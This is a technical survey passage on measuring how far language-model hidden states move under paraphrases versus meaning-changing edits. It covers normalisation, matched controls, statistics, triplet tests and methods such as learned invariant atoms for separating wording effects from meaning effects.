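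*BERTScore* (2019), which scores generated text by its similarity to a reference text, uses nearly the same correction. It rescales a similarity *R* to (*R* − *b*)/(1 − *b*), where *b* is the average similarity of a million random sentence pairs. If *R* is 0.95 and *b* is 0.8, the rescaled similarity is 0.75, which is one minus the normalised drift of 0.25.

Dividing by the upper reference changes comparisons between layers and between models, but not which of two paraphrases moved the hidden state further at the same layer of the same model. It doesn't fix a bad distance measure. If one outlier dimension dominates both the drift and the upper reference, it dominates their ratio too.

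Normalised drift still depends on the distance measure. For vectors of equal length, a value of 0.25 with cosine distance becomes 0.5 with Euclidean distance.

Euclidean distances, including *d*_same, need to be squared before subtraction. Khatri found that the noise had no consistent direction, and random noise at right angles to a real displacement adds to its square. For example, a real displacement of 3 with noise of 4 gives a measured distance of 5. Subtracting the noise directly gives 1, while subtracting the squares gives 25 − 16 = 9, whose square root is the correct displacement, 3. Cosine distance already behaves like a squared distance, so direct subtraction works well for small changes.

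The ratio becomes unstable when unrelated prompts are almost as close as identical ones. If the average cosine between unrelated prompts is 0.99, *d*_unrelated is only 0.01. If that estimate is off by up to 0.002 either way, the normalised value of a drift of 0.0025 could be anywhere from 0.21 to 0.31. Centring the hidden states first usually gives a larger and more useful denominator.

"Unrelated" also needs a definition. Two arithmetic problems are more alike than an arithmetic problem and a news report, so using only arithmetic problems will usually give a smaller *d*_unrelated and a larger normalised drift. *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts* (2026) compares stories by different models. For each prompt, it uses the three most similar other prompts as a stricter reference than random ones. *Representation Interventions Enable Lifelong Knowledge Memory Control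 in LLMs* (2025) selects unrelated prompts that share many words with the original. Their average word overlap was 0.61, compared with 0.51 for paraphrases, but their hidden states were further from the original's than those of the paraphrases. Reporting both a random and a close reference shows how much the choice matters.

### Matched controls

A drift well above the noise may still be unrelated to the property under study. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 14.9% of them. Paraphrasing a single sentence changed 14.1% of the answers, a statistically indistinguishable rate. Without the paraphrase comparison, the gender swap result would have looked like evidence of bias.

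In a second experiment, the team changed gender or style in clinical cases and asked two Llama models three questions about treatment. Of the 24 combinations of change, question and model, 14 had effects larger than the variation between repeated samples. Only two of those 14 remained significant when compared with paraphrases. Variation between repeated runs is therefore too weak a control for claims about the effect of a particular kind of change.

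The control paraphrases have to alter about as much text as the targeted edits. When Yang and colleagues increased the share of altered tokens from 5% to 60%, the share of changed answers on one question rose from 6% to 14%. They therefore used a language model to write each control paraphrase, allowing up to 50 attempts to match the targeted edit's share of altered tokens within half a percentage point. If none matched, they took the closest one that changed fewer tokens.

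These experiments measured answers rather than hidden states, but the same design applies to drift. Measuring drift for paraphrases that change different amounts of text would show how strongly it depends on how much is changed. The table lists possible controls for the problem of comparing prompt changes that aren't directly comparable.

| Change under study | Control | What the two share |
|---|---|---|
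| "four apples" becomes "five apples" | "buys" becomes "purchases" | Number of words changed and approximate position |
| Adding "The shop also stocks seven kinds of tea" | Adding "The shop also stocks several kinds of tea" | Length, position and topic, but not the irrelevant number |
| Adding "Ugh, this homework is ruining my evening!" | Adding "So, this homework is for Tuesday evening." | Length, position and topic, but not the emotion |
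| A language model's angry rewrite | The same model's neutral rewrite | The generator and its habits of style |

Texts with the same number of words can have different numbers of tokens, so the match needs checking with the model's own tokenizer. Position matters because an edit near the start can alter more hidden states than one near the end. The control in the last row is important for any study that generates its prompts automatically, because a language model asked for an angry version may also shorten sentences or reorder facts. A neutral rewrite by the same model can be used to measure how much drift those changes cause.

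Researchers sometimes correct for length afterwards, with a regression. In *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models*, Singh, Le and colleagues (2026) built a score for whether a model behaves as if it is reasoning step by step without being asked. They tested the score on one-step sums and factual questions, which should need no such reasoning. It was still significantly positive in five of eight tests, but in only one after they adjusted for output length. They point out that the adjustment can also remove a real effect if hidden reasoning makes the output longer. Matching prompt lengths in advance avoids that problem.

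A method also needs to be tested on one change that should have an effect and one that shouldn't. Yang and colleagues asked whether a patient was male, and swapping the patient's gender changed at least 87% of answers. When they instead raised the patient's age by one year and asked the same question, four of their five measures showed no significant effect. The fifth showed a significant effect, with a p-value just below 0.05.

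No control differs from the edit only in the property under study, because changing the property also changes the words. A control paraphrase that accidentally changes the meaning raises the baseline drift and can hide a real effect. So if an edit causes no more drift than its control, the experiment couldn't distinguish the two changes, but the property may still have an effect.

### Checking the prompts

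Singh and colleagues checked all 400 paraphrases that a small Qwen model had written for their 200 questions. In 13, the numbers differed from the original but the quantities were equivalent, such as "10 years" for "a decade". Some paraphrases included the result of part of the calculation. One replaced a statement that someone had five pen pals and stopped writing to two with "the remaining 3", which makes the problem easier without changing its answer.

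Other faults were more common. Six paraphrases stopped in the middle of a sentence, and 138 of the 200 questions received the same rewording twice. For eight of the 50 GSM8K questions, the supposed rewordings were exact copies, so the answers agreed automatically. The copies would also have zero drift, so if the other 42 questions averaged a drift of 0.05, including the copies would lower the average to 0.042.

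Automatic filters also make mistakes. In *VWEN*, Nguyen (2026) built a collection of Vietnamese paraphrases from about 341,000 candidate examples. One filter used embedding similarity, the cosine between the vectors a separate model assigns to two texts. Genuine paraphrases scored 0.95 to 0.99, so the filter could not separate them from near-duplicates.

Another filter used an inference classifier, a model that predicts whether one sentence follows from another. Nguyen accepted a paraphrase only if the classifier predicted that each sentence followed from the other. Pairs that failed in both directions were candidates for examples of changed meaning, but the classifier had mislabelled about half of them. A second classifier, used to score the finished models, accepted rewordings that were not paraphrases. Models trained on an older dataset sometimes turned a question into a statement that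 answered it, and the classifier labelled 60% to 68% of those statements as paraphrases. In a drift study, such a rewording would reveal the answer.

Embedding similarity is a particularly poor way to filter paraphrases for a drift study because it is close to the quantity being measured. Embeddings often come from the hidden states of another language model, so keeping only paraphrases with embeddings similar to the original's tends to keep those with small drift. Nguyen found that requiring a BERTScore of at least 0.8 removed every paraphrase with substantially new wording and structure.

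A filter that removes high-drift paraphrases can reverse a result. Suppose valid paraphrases have drifts spread evenly from 0.02 to 0.20, averaging 0.11, while meaning-changing edits average 0.08. If the filter removes every paraphrase with a drift above 0.10, the rest average 0.06. The paraphrases now appear to move the hidden state less than the edits do, although the full set moves it more. One-word edits would mostly pass the same filter because they leave the text nearly intact.

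Checking the meaning directly is safer. A script can compare the numbers and names, and a person or a strong model can solve the reworded problem without seeing the original. The solver should not be the model under study, or the filter will keep only the rewordings that this model handles well. Researchers should finish rejecting rewordings before they compute the drift, and should report how many prompts each check removed.

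### Statistics

Paraphrases of one problem share its numbers and story, so their drifts tend to be similar. If 100 problems have *m* variants each and the drifts within a problem have a correlation of *ρ*, the variance of the average is

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

times what it would be if all the variants were independent. With 20 variants and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 10.5. The 2,000 measurements then contain about as much information as 190 independent ones, and an analysis that ignores this makes the standard error about three times too small.

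To resample by base problem, the researcher draws 100 problems at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and keeps all the variants and controls of each one. The researcher recomputes the average for each of thousands of draws, and the middle 95% of those averages gives a 95% confidence interval. Yang and colleagues used the same draw for the targeted edits and their controls, which kept them paired.

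Each draw should also recompute the centring mean and *d*_unrelated, since both are estimates. If a problem appears twice in a draw, its two copies must not count as an unrelated pair. Otherwise, the upper reference would include distances between a problem and its own paraphrase.

The coin-toss permutation test for searching layers can also compare a change with its control at a single layer. For each problem, one coin toss should decide whether to swap the labels "change" and "control" for all of its variants together. Swapping labels between problems would mix the effect of the change with differences between the problems.

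The number of problems limits how strong the evidence can be. With nine problems, there are only 2⁹ = 512 ways to assign the labels, so the smallest possible one-sided *p*-value is 1/512, or about 0.002. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.0016 for 32 layers, so no layer could reach significance with nine problems, however many paraphrases each one had. The permutation test on the largest difference at any layer is less strict.

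With enough prompts, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. When Yang and colleagues swapped the gender in 4,472 short biographies, Qwen3-32B changed its choice between "professor" and "nurse" only 0.7 percentage points more often than after a paraphrase, but the difference had a *p*-value below 0.001. A drift study should therefore report the size of the difference in normalised units, with its confidence interval.

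The average can also hide what happens to individual prompts. Khatri compared probes' verdicts on the 20th generated token under different batch sizes and number formats. 2.8% of the verdicts changed, but average accuracy changed by only 0.31 percentage points because changes in one direction mostly cancelled those in the other. An average normalised drift of 0.10 could mean that all ten problems moved by 0.10, or that nine moved by 0.01 and one by 0.91. Plotting one point per problem distinguishes these cases, as does reporting the share of problems in which the change moved the hidden state further than its control did.

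## Does a paraphrase move the hidden state less than a change of meaning?

A sentence's hidden state is often closer to that of a sentence with nearly the same words but a different meaning than to that of its own paraphrase. This happens at every depth of the models tested so far. How often it happens depends on the layer, the method for turning a text into one vector, and the kind of meaning that changes.

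### The triplet test

One way to test this uses three texts: an anchor *a*, a paraphrase *p*, and a meaning-changing edit *e* that keeps most of the anchor's words. At a given layer, the triplet passes if the anchor and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the edit:

*d*(*a*, *p*) < min{*d*(*a*, *e*), *d*(*p*, *e*)}

The success rate at layer *ℓ* is the share of the *N* triplets that pass:

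SR_ℓ = (1/*N*) Σ **1**[*d*_ℓ(*a*, *p*) < min{*d*_ℓ(*a*, *e*), *d*_ℓ(*p*, *e*)}]

**1**[…] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. For example, suppose the anchor is the apples-and-oranges problem, the paraphrase is its rewording, and the edit is the version with "five apples". The distances in this table are invented.

| Layer | Anchor to paraphrase | Anchor to edit | Paraphrase to edit | Result |
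|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.42 | 0.15 | 0.44 | Fails |
| 15 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.28 | Fails |
| 25 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.38 | Passes |

At layer 5, the edit is much closer to the anchor than the paraphrase is. At layer 15, the anchor is closer to its paraphrase than to the edit, but the triplet still fails because the paraphrase is closer to the edit than to the anchor. The triplet adds 0, 0 and 1 to the counts for the three layers.

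If the three distances were in random order, the anchor and paraphrase would be the closest pair a third of the time. A success rate well below a third therefore means that shared wording brings the edit closer to the anchor.

The test depends only on the order of the distances, so it needs no baseline from unrelated prompts. Outlier dimensions can still distort the result.

### Results on facts and captions

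In 2026, researchers ran this test on Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 models, with and without instruction tuning. They also tested two embedding models, Qwen3-Embedding-8B and KaLM-Embedding-Gemma3-12B, which have extra training to place texts with similar meanings close together. They scaled every vector to length 1 and measured Euclidean distance, which then ranks pairs in the same order as cosine distance.

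The triplets came from two datasets. One of them, CounterFact, contains unfinished statements of fact, such as "Justin Fleming was originally from". The paraphrase replaces "originally from" with "native to", and the edit names a different person. The researchers used 5,000 facts with 25 triplets each, or 125,000 in all.

SugarCrepe++ supplied another 4,752 triplets, made from image captions. Its edits replace or swap an object, an attribute or a relation. For the caption "A motorcycle is parked inside of a building", the edit changes "inside" to "outside", while the paraphrase describes the building as containing the motorcycle.

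The general-purpose models failed on some triplets at every depth. Their success rates with mean pooling often dipped around 40% to 60% of the way through the layers and then recovered, while their rates with last-token states stayed flat or rose slowly over the same layers. Only the later layers separated paraphrases from edits more reliably, and failures on SugarCrepe++ were still common there. No model reached a success rate of 50% at any layer with mean pooling when the edit replaced an attribute, such as "open" with "closed".

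Instruction tuning made little difference to success rates in the first half of the network, but in the second half the tuned models' rates rose faster. The shape of the curves depended little on the instruction placed before the text. For Gemma 3, the curves for several instructions had an average distance correlation (a measure of dependence from 0 to 1) of 0.993 with mean pooling and 0.78 with last-token states.

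The embedding models were almost perfect on CounterFact, where the edit usually changes a name, but did much worse on SugarCrepe++. There they did best when the caption's main object changed, and poorly when only a colour, a size or a spatial relation changed. Training a model to judge similarity therefore doesn't guarantee that its vectors reflect every change of meaning.

Mean pooling generally did better than the last token, most clearly on CounterFact. The researchers take this as a sign that the last token is more sensitive to wording, but the gap may also come from the prompts' final words. In the Fleming example, the anchor and the edit both end in "from", while the paraphrase ends in "to". The last-token method therefore compares the anchor with the edit at the same word, but with the paraphrase at a different word. SugarCrepe++ captions mostly end in a full stop in every version,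 and there the last token was often about as good as mean pooling. Adding the same ending to all three CounterFact prompts would show how much of the gap comes from the final word.

### What else the edit shares with the anchor

The edit usually keeps the anchor's sentence structure as well as its words. The SugarCrepe++ paraphrase about the motorcycle changes the subject, the verb and the word order, while the edit changes one preposition. A failure could come from any of these differences.

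Sentence structure alone can have a large effect on the hidden state. Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, matched about 2,000 short English sentences with "syntax twins", which have the same sequence of parts of speech but unrelated meanings. "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" has the twin "A clever fox hid behind a bush". They measured how closely the nearest neighbours matched between the two sets of sentences, on a scale where random pairing gives 0 and identical neighbours give 1. In DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters), the score was above 0.7 at every layer when they joined the states of the last six tokens into one vector. It was lower, but still above 0.4, when they averaged those states, which discards the word order.

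Separate evidence suggests that individual words matter. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) compared pairs of words that share a form but not a meaning, such as "bank" in a sentence about rivers and "bank" in one about money, with pairs that share a meaning but not a form, such as "sofa" and "couch". In nine models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters, the pairs that shared a form had the higher cosine similarity. In GPT-2, the paper's index of this effect fell with depth from 0.74 to 0.29, but the index remained above zero at every layer of every model.

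This comparison doesn't involve rewriting a sentence, so differences in the amount of rewritten text can't explain its result. The triplet test is more open to this explanation, and a fairer version would use paraphrases that change as few words as the edits do.

### Why words still matter when a probe can't recover them

The researchers behind the triplet test also trained linear probes to identify each input token from its hidden state. For a hidden state *h*, the probe computes

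*z* = *Wh* + *b*

and compares the direction of *z* with the model's input embedding for every token in the vocabulary. The token with the highest cosine is the probe's answer. The researchers trained a separate *W* and *b* for each layer on Wikipedia text and left the model itself unchanged.

The probes were very accurate in the earliest layers and least accurate in roughly the middle half of the network. Accuracy then partly recovered before falling again near the output. Li and Subramani probed 25 models in *Model Internal Sleuthing* and also found that word identity is prominent early and weakens with depth. Inflectional features (a word's grammatical form) remained easy to decode throughout.

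In the triplet study, shared wording caused the most failures in the same layers where the probes did worst. Wording can affect the triplet test even where a probe can't recover it. The probe has to pick the right token out of a whole vocabulary using only a linear transformation, whereas shared wording can affect the triplet test as long as similarly worded texts produce similar vectors. Two prompts with nearly the same words in the same order go through nearly the same computation, so their states can remain close even after the model has transformed them into something the probe can't decode.

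Losing word identity can directly cause failures. Suppose that in an early layer the state at "inside" is (1, 0) and the state at "outside" is (0, 1), which are 1.41 apart. If they become (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8) in a middle layer, they are only 0.28 apart, and a probe will confuse them more easily. Because only this word distinguishes the edited motorcycle caption from the anchor, those two captions have also moved closer together, while the paraphrase still differs from both in structure. Measuring the distance between the states at the edited word at each layer would show whether this happens in practice.

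### Are the middle layers the worst or the best?

The same researchers conclude that the middle layers represent meaning poorly and that better representations form later. Besides the triplets, they tested each layer on standard benchmarks. Scores for classification, retrieval and sentence similarity dipped in the middle layers, while reranking scores barely changed with depth and clustering scores generally rose.

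Skean and colleagues and Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found nearly the opposite, with the middle layers doing best in their tests. The two sides partly agree, since both found that the final layer is often not the best. The triplet researchers' highest benchmark scores usually came at the final layer or a few layers before it. The choice of tasks may explain part of the remaining disagreement. Skean and colleagues averaged over classification, clustering and reranking, and two of those three showed no dip in the later study.

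The result also depends on the model. In DeepSeek-V3, Acevedo and colleagues found that paraphrases had low similarity in the early layers and high similarity in the central ones, with a clear fall only at the last layer. In Gemma 3 12B, the stage of high similarity came earlier, and a dip followed. The triplet researchers tested the same Gemma model, so a feature of that model could explain some of their result, but not all of it, because they also report the dip in Llama 3.2.

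The two kinds of test also differ in difficulty. At the best layer of DeepSeek-V3, a sentence's paraphrase was among its three closest matches 85% of the time, but the competing sentences were paraphrases of other sentences and weren't designed to share the original's words. A model can match "We must carefully observe the rules" to its paraphrase among unrelated sentences and still fail when one competitor is the original with "must" changed to "need not".

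Mean pooling could also produce a dip in the middle layers. The triplet researchers averaged over all tokens, including the first, which often has a massive activation. If *M* is the first token's state, *S* is the sum of the other states and *T* is the number of tokens, the pooled vector is (*M* + *S*)/*T*. Scaling this to length 1 removes *T*. When *M* is the same in every text and far longer than *S*, the distance between two texts is approximately

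‖*S*₁ − *S*₂‖ / ‖*M*‖

where *S*₁ and *S*₂ are the parts of the two sums at right angles to *M*. The comparison therefore uses sums and not averages, which makes it sensitive to length. Suppose *M* has a length of 1,000 and each ordinary token adds 1 in some shared direction. A paraphrase with three more tokens than the anchor is then at least 0.003 away from it. An edit that replaces one token with another at a distance of 1.4 is only 0.0014 away. The triplet fails because the paraphrase is longer, whatever it means.

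The timing fits this explanation fairly well. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that the first token's state dominates from about 20% to 85% of the way through the layers, and that the other tokens' states begin to grow at 40% to 60%. The effect should also be weaker for last-token states, and those showed no clear dip. But the first token's dominance can't be the only cause. The triplet researchers also trained probes to identify the sense of individual words in Gemma 3 12B, and these did worse at mid-depth even though they involved no averaging. Repeating the triplet test without the first token would show how much of the dip remains.

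### Matched rewrites in multiple-choice prompts

Eliasof (2026), in *How Language Models Compress and Compare*, studied the same question with a different measure. He looked at how the tokens within one prompt relate to one another, and then at how a rewrite changes those relations. For a prompt with *T* tokens and *D* coordinates per state, he subtracts the average state from each token's state to get a matrix *H*_c with one row per token, and computes

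*C* = *H*_c *H*_cᵀ / *D*

The entry *C*ᵢⱼ is the covariance between the states of tokens *i* and *j*. For a multiple-choice prompt, Eliasof computes a "cross/self" ratio by dividing the average absolute covariance between tokens in different answers by the average between tokens in the same answer. A higher ratio means the states of competing answers are more strongly related.

He applied three kinds of change to each example: a rewrite that kept the meaning, an edit that changed it, and a superficial control matched to the edit. The meaning-changing edits lowered the ratio in the late layers compared with the superficial control. But the rewrites that kept the meaning also changed the late-layer geometry a great deal, sometimes by more than the meaning-changing edits did, so the comparison with the control is not enough to show an effect of meaning.

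Eliasof therefore doesn't call the result semantic. Each natural-language change altered both content and wording, and the experiment couldn't separate the two effects. A superficial control can match the edit in some respects and still differ in others that affect the states, as the large effect of the harmless rewrites shows.

A smaller experiment controlled the wording more tightly. It used questions such as "Alice is left of Bob. Who is on the left?", with Alice and Bob as the candidate answers. One version changed "left of" to "right of", which made Bob the correct answer. Another replaced Alice and Bob with Clara and David throughout, so the first person named was still the correct answer. All versions had to have the same number of tokens, in total and in each candidate answer, which left 30 usable sets for Pythia-2.8B and 20 for Qwen2.5-7B. In both models, reversing the relation changed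 the late-layer statistic more than renaming the people did.

That statistic is the covariance between the context and the correct answer minus the covariance between the context and the wrong answer, divided by the average size of the entries in *C*. It differs from the cross/self ratio and can change even when no hidden state moves, because it depends on which answer is correct. Suppose the context has a covariance of 0.3 with "Alice" and 0.1 with "Bob". Before division, the statistic is 0.2 when Alice is correct. If the question changes so that Bob is correct, but the covariances stay the same, the statistic becomes −0.2. Renaming the people doesn't cause this reversal. Eliasof notes that the measured effect includes this change in which answer counts as correct. Reporting the covariances for the first and second person separately would avoid this problem.

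Other properties of *C* hardly respond to either kind of change. Eliasof identified the run of layers in which the token states are most compressed, meaning that a few directions account for most of their covariance, and measured how much the runs before and after a change overlapped, where 1 is a perfect match. The overlap was 0.954 when longer instructions were added to the prompt and 0.968 when the correct answer was replaced with a plausible wrong one. The confidence intervals overlap almost completely, so anyone using this measure to detect a change of meaning would miss the loss of the correct answer.

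### Why distance doesn't reveal a change of meaning

Euclidean distance adds up squared changes in every direction, whether or not later layers use that direction to work out the answer. Suppose that changing "four apples" to "five apples" moves a hidden state by 3 in the one direction that records the quantity, while a paraphrase doesn't move it in that direction but moves it by 1 in each of 100 others, which reflect word choice and sentence structure. The paraphrase then has the larger distance, √100 or 10 compared with 3, although only the change of quantity affects the answer.

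A raw distance between two prompts therefore doesn't show whether the meaning changed. Wording or spacing alone can produce a large distance, as with the added spaces that kept similarity low in *TokDrift* or the emotional rewrites in TEMPER. A one-word edit can change the answer while producing only a small distance. A threshold doesn't solve the problem, because in the example any cut-off that flags the edit also flags the paraphrase.

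The same weakness affects tools that use hidden states to judge meaning. For each of 500 news articles, the triplet researchers had a language model write a text that reused the article's words but was unrelated to its subject. They then scored this text and the article's real summary. BERTScore, which compares token states from a language model, scored the irrelevant text at least as high as the summary in 64% of cases. BARTScore, which uses the probability that a model would generate the text, did so in 20%.

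Shared wording also affected the side effects of editing a model's knowledge. Llama-3-8B was given 2,000 edits with AlphaEdit, a method that changes a model's weights to alter particular facts, and then tested on prompts about other facts, which the edits should have left alone. The most likely next token changed for 56.6% of the prompts worded like an edit and for 49.3% of those worded differently. Unwanted changes were therefore more common with similar wording, but most of the damage did not depend on it.

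## Can drift from wording be separated from drift from meaning?

The distance between two hidden states combines the effects of wording and meaning. If wording and meaning moved hidden states in different directions, researchers could split each displacement and measure the two effects separately. Experiments have found directions that respond more to meaning than to wording, but the separation is partial, and how well they separate the two depends heavily on the choice of paraphrases.

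### Splitting a displacement

Suppose paraphrases move a hidden state only along *w* = (1, 0) and meaning changes move it only along *m* = (0, 1). If a rewrite that changes both moves the state by (2, 3), the wording part is (2, 0) and the meaning part is (0, 3). With more dimensions, let the columns of a matrix *U* be the directions that paraphrases use, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. Then

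Δ = *UU*ᵀΔ + (*I* − *UU*ᵀ)Δ

The first term is the part of the displacement along the paraphrase directions. The second is what remains after projecting them out.

The split misclassifies drift when the wording and meaning directions overlap. Let *w* still be (1, 0), but let meaning changes move the state along *m* = (0.8, 0.6). An edit that changes only the meaning, by 5 units, moves the state by (4, 3). Projecting out *w* leaves (0, 3), so 16 of the 25 units of squared length count as wording drift when none should.

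A researcher who knows both directions can avoid this error by solving Δ = *aw* + *bm*, which correctly gives *a* = 0 and *b* = 5. But the solution becomes unstable when the directions are close. If *m* is (0.995, 0.1), an error of 0.1 in the second coordinate of Δ changes *b* by 1.

Drift from wording can be impossible to separate from drift from meaning using the displacement alone. Suppose a hidden state has three dimensions, and paraphrases move it along both (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), while meaning changes move it along (0.6, 0.8, 0). A displacement of (3, 4, 0) could then be a meaning change of 5 units or a paraphrase that moved the state 3 units along the first direction and 4 along the second.

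### Averaging, projection and regression

Averaging the hidden states of many paraphrases is the simplest way to reduce the effect of wording. If each state is a shared meaning vector plus an independent deviation that averages zero, averaging 25 paraphrases shrinks the typical deviation to a fifth of its length. Subtracting the average for "four apples" from the average for "five apples" then leaves mostly the change in quantity. Deviations that all the paraphrases share don't cancel, however. If a language model writes all the paraphrases in a formal style, the average keeps the effect of formality, though the subtraction removes it if both sets are equally formal.

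Acevedo and colleagues used averaged hidden states to separate meaning from grammar in DeepSeek-V3. They averaged over each sentence's translations into six languages to get a meaning vector, and over unrelated sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech to get a grammar vector. They then removed each sentence's component along one of these vectors and tested what was left. The table gives the result at the best layer for each test.

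| Removed from the hidden state | Grammar identified correctly | Paraphrase among the three closest matches |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85% | 85% |
| Meaning vector | 85% | 66% |
| Grammar vector | 10% | 90% |

The separation was less clean in another test. Removing the grammar vector made the nearest neighbours of sentences match those of their paraphrases less well, so it also removed some information about meaning. Together, the two vectors accounted for at most about 40% of the squared length of the hidden states in the central layers.

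A second method computes the displacements for many paraphrases, finds their main directions with principal component analysis (PCA), and projects those out. It assumes that these directions carry no meaning and that new paraphrases will also move the state along them. The researcher has to test the method on paraphrases that were not used to find the directions. Twenty displacements span at most 20 directions, so removing all those directions reduces the drift of the original 20 paraphrases to exactly zero. If the hidden state has 4,096 coordinates, a new paraphrase can still move it in 4,076 other directions.

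Regression works with the size of the drift and ignores its direction:

drift = *b*₀ + *b*₁(edit distance) + *b*₂(change in length) + *b*₃(meaning changed) + error

Edit distance counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. The last variable is 1 for a meaning-changing edit and 0 for a paraphrase, so *b*₃ estimates the extra drift from a change of meaning when the amount of rewording is the same.

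Edit distance is worth adjusting for. *On the Sentence Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) found that BERT's similarity scores correlated with edit distance at −0.50, compared with −0.25 for human ratings of the same sentence pairs. But the regression assumes that edit distance and length capture everything relevant about wording, and that their effects are linear. The data must also include paraphrases and edits of similar sizes. If every paraphrase changes ten words and every edit changes one, no paraphrase can be compared with an edit at the same edit distance, and *b*₃ depends entirely on the assumption of linearity.

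### Learning from both kinds of change

These methods find paraphrase directions without checking whether meaning changes use them too. Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong (2026), in *Invariant Features in Language Models*, looked for directions along which meaning changes move the state a lot and paraphrases move it little. For a direction *v*, they maximize

*λ*(*v*) = *v*ᵀ*S*_c*v* / *v*ᵀ*S*_p*v*

Here *v*ᵀ*S*_c*v* is the average squared movement along *v* under meaning changes, and *v*ᵀ*S*_p*v* is the same average under paraphrases. Suppose the average squared movement under paraphrases is 9 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second, while under meaning changes it is 4 along each. The ratio is 4/9 for the first coordinate and 4 for the second, so the method ranks the second higher. For the whole vector, the ratio is (4 + 4)/(9 + 1) = 8/10, because paraphrases move it further overall than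 meaning changes do.

The team fitted separate directions for each of 1,400 anchor sentences, using half of its 20 paraphrases and 20 meaning changes. They then tested nine models by replacing part of an anchor's last-token state with the same part of another sentence's state and measuring the KL divergence between the next-token predictions before and after the swap.

| Part replaced | Taken from a paraphrase | Taken from a meaning-changing edit |
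|---|---|---|
| Along the fitted directions | 0.03 to 0.05 | 0.34 to 0.43 |
| Everything else | 0.12 to 0.15 | 0.11 to 0.14 |

The fitted directions respond to meaning, but the rest of the state, which should contain only wording, also affects the prediction. Replacing this remainder with the one from a paraphrase changed the prediction about three times as much as replacing the part meant to capture meaning. Dasgupta and colleagues acknowledge that the remainder probably contains some meaning. Wording can also legitimately affect the next token, since a model may begin its reply to a casual question differently from its reply to a formal one.

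### Invariant Atoms

Fitting new directions for every anchor doesn't show whether any directions work for many prompts. In *Invariant Atoms*, Ahtesham and Zhong (2026), from the same laboratory, trained one set of directions per model, shared across anchors. Their dataset has 1,400 anchors on 274 topics, with an average of about 24 paraphrases and 21 meaning changes each. A Mistral model wrote the paraphrases in eight styles, such as formal, casual and verbose, and made seven types of meaning change, including negation, quantity and entity ("dolphins" to "whales").

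They used seven models with 7 to 16 billion parameters and took the hidden state at the last token of each sentence, from one layer per model. They standardized every coordinate, then learned 256 directions, which they call atoms. These form the columns of a matrix *A*. The first training loss measures how poorly a combination of atoms rebuilds the *N* displacements caused by meaning changes:

*L*_sem = (1/*N*) Σ ‖Δₙ − *Aα*ₙ‖²

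The list *α*ₙ contains the amount of each atom to use, and at most 32 of the 256 amounts can differ from zero. The second loss penalizes any response to the *M* paraphrase displacements:

*L*_nui = (1/*M*) Σ ‖*A*ᵀΔₘ‖²

A third term keeps the atoms nearly at right angles. After training on half of each anchor's variants, Ahtesham and Zhong scored the atoms on the other half with a selectivity ratio:

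S/T = average over meaning changes of ‖*A*ᵀΔₙ‖² / *e*ₙ

Here *e*ₙ is the average of ‖*A*ᵀΔ‖² over the paraphrases of the same anchor. A value of 2 means meaning changes produce twice the squared response that paraphrases do.

| Model | Learned atoms | PCA directions | Random directions | Learned ÷ random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 1.27 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 1.9 |
| LLaMA | 1.88 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 2.4 |
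| Gemma | 1.59 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 2.7 |
| Qwen | 1.63 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 2.3 |
| GLM | 2.05 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 2.4 |
| DeepSeek | 1.05 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 1.8 |
| Falcon | 1.68 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 2.0 |

The random column shows how far the whole vector moved. On average, *K* random directions at right angles to each other capture a share *K*/*d* of any displacement's squared length, where *d* is the number of coordinates. That share is the same for paraphrases and meaning changes, so it cancels in the ratio. Random values of 0.57 to 0.86 therefore suggest that meaning changes produced 57% to 86% of the squared movement that paraphrases did. Taking square roots gives the difference in distance: paraphrases moved the state roughly 8% to 32% further, which agrees with the failures in the triplet test.

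Part of this may come from a difference in the last token, as in the triplet test. Changing "battery storage" to "capacitor storage" in a question leaves the question mark at the end, but turning the question into a command usually replaces it with a full stop. Atoms that are insensitive to final punctuation would then have a higher S/T even if they were no better at separating other changes in wording from changes in meaning.

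The learned atoms roughly double the ratio, but they still respond strongly to paraphrases. In DeepSeek, their squared responses to paraphrases and to meaning changes are almost equal. The atoms also leave about half of the displacement's squared length unexplained, because the reconstruction error averaged 68% to 77% of the displacement's length.

The separation comes almost entirely from penalizing responses to paraphrases. Without that penalty, the atoms reconstructed the displacements slightly better, but S/T fell to between 0.58 and 1.02, close to the random values. Most of the directions that accurately describe meaning changes are therefore also directions along which paraphrases move the hidden states.

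Selectivity also varied by type of change. In four of the models, S/T was 1.69 to 4.82 for negation and 0.91 to 1.76 for quantity changes, such as "four" to "five". For entity swaps it was only 0.49 to 0.58, so even the learned atoms responded more to paraphrases than to the swaps. The high scores for negation may partly reflect vocabulary, because many negations add the same few words, such as "not" or "never".

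Five training runs recovered similar but not identical atoms. The average cosine similarity between each atom and its closest counterpart in another run was 0.66 to 0.77. All the runs started from the same PCA directions, so their similarity doesn't establish that the atoms are the only good set.

### Do the directions work on new prompts?

Ahtesham and Zhong repeated the training without 284 of the anchors and tested the atoms on those. S/T ranged from 0.96 to 1.76, with only DeepSeek below 1. However, the dataset has about five anchors per topic, and the split allowed anchors on the same topic to fall in both the training and held-out sets. An atom that came to represent dolphins from a training anchor could therefore have been useful for a held-out anchor about dolphins. The result shows that the atoms transfer to new anchors, but not that they transfer to new topics.

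Adjusting the strength of each atom to suit the anchor raised S/T for familiar anchors in all seven models, to between 1.26 and 2.19. For unfamiliar anchors, the adjusted atoms did worse than the shared ones in every model.

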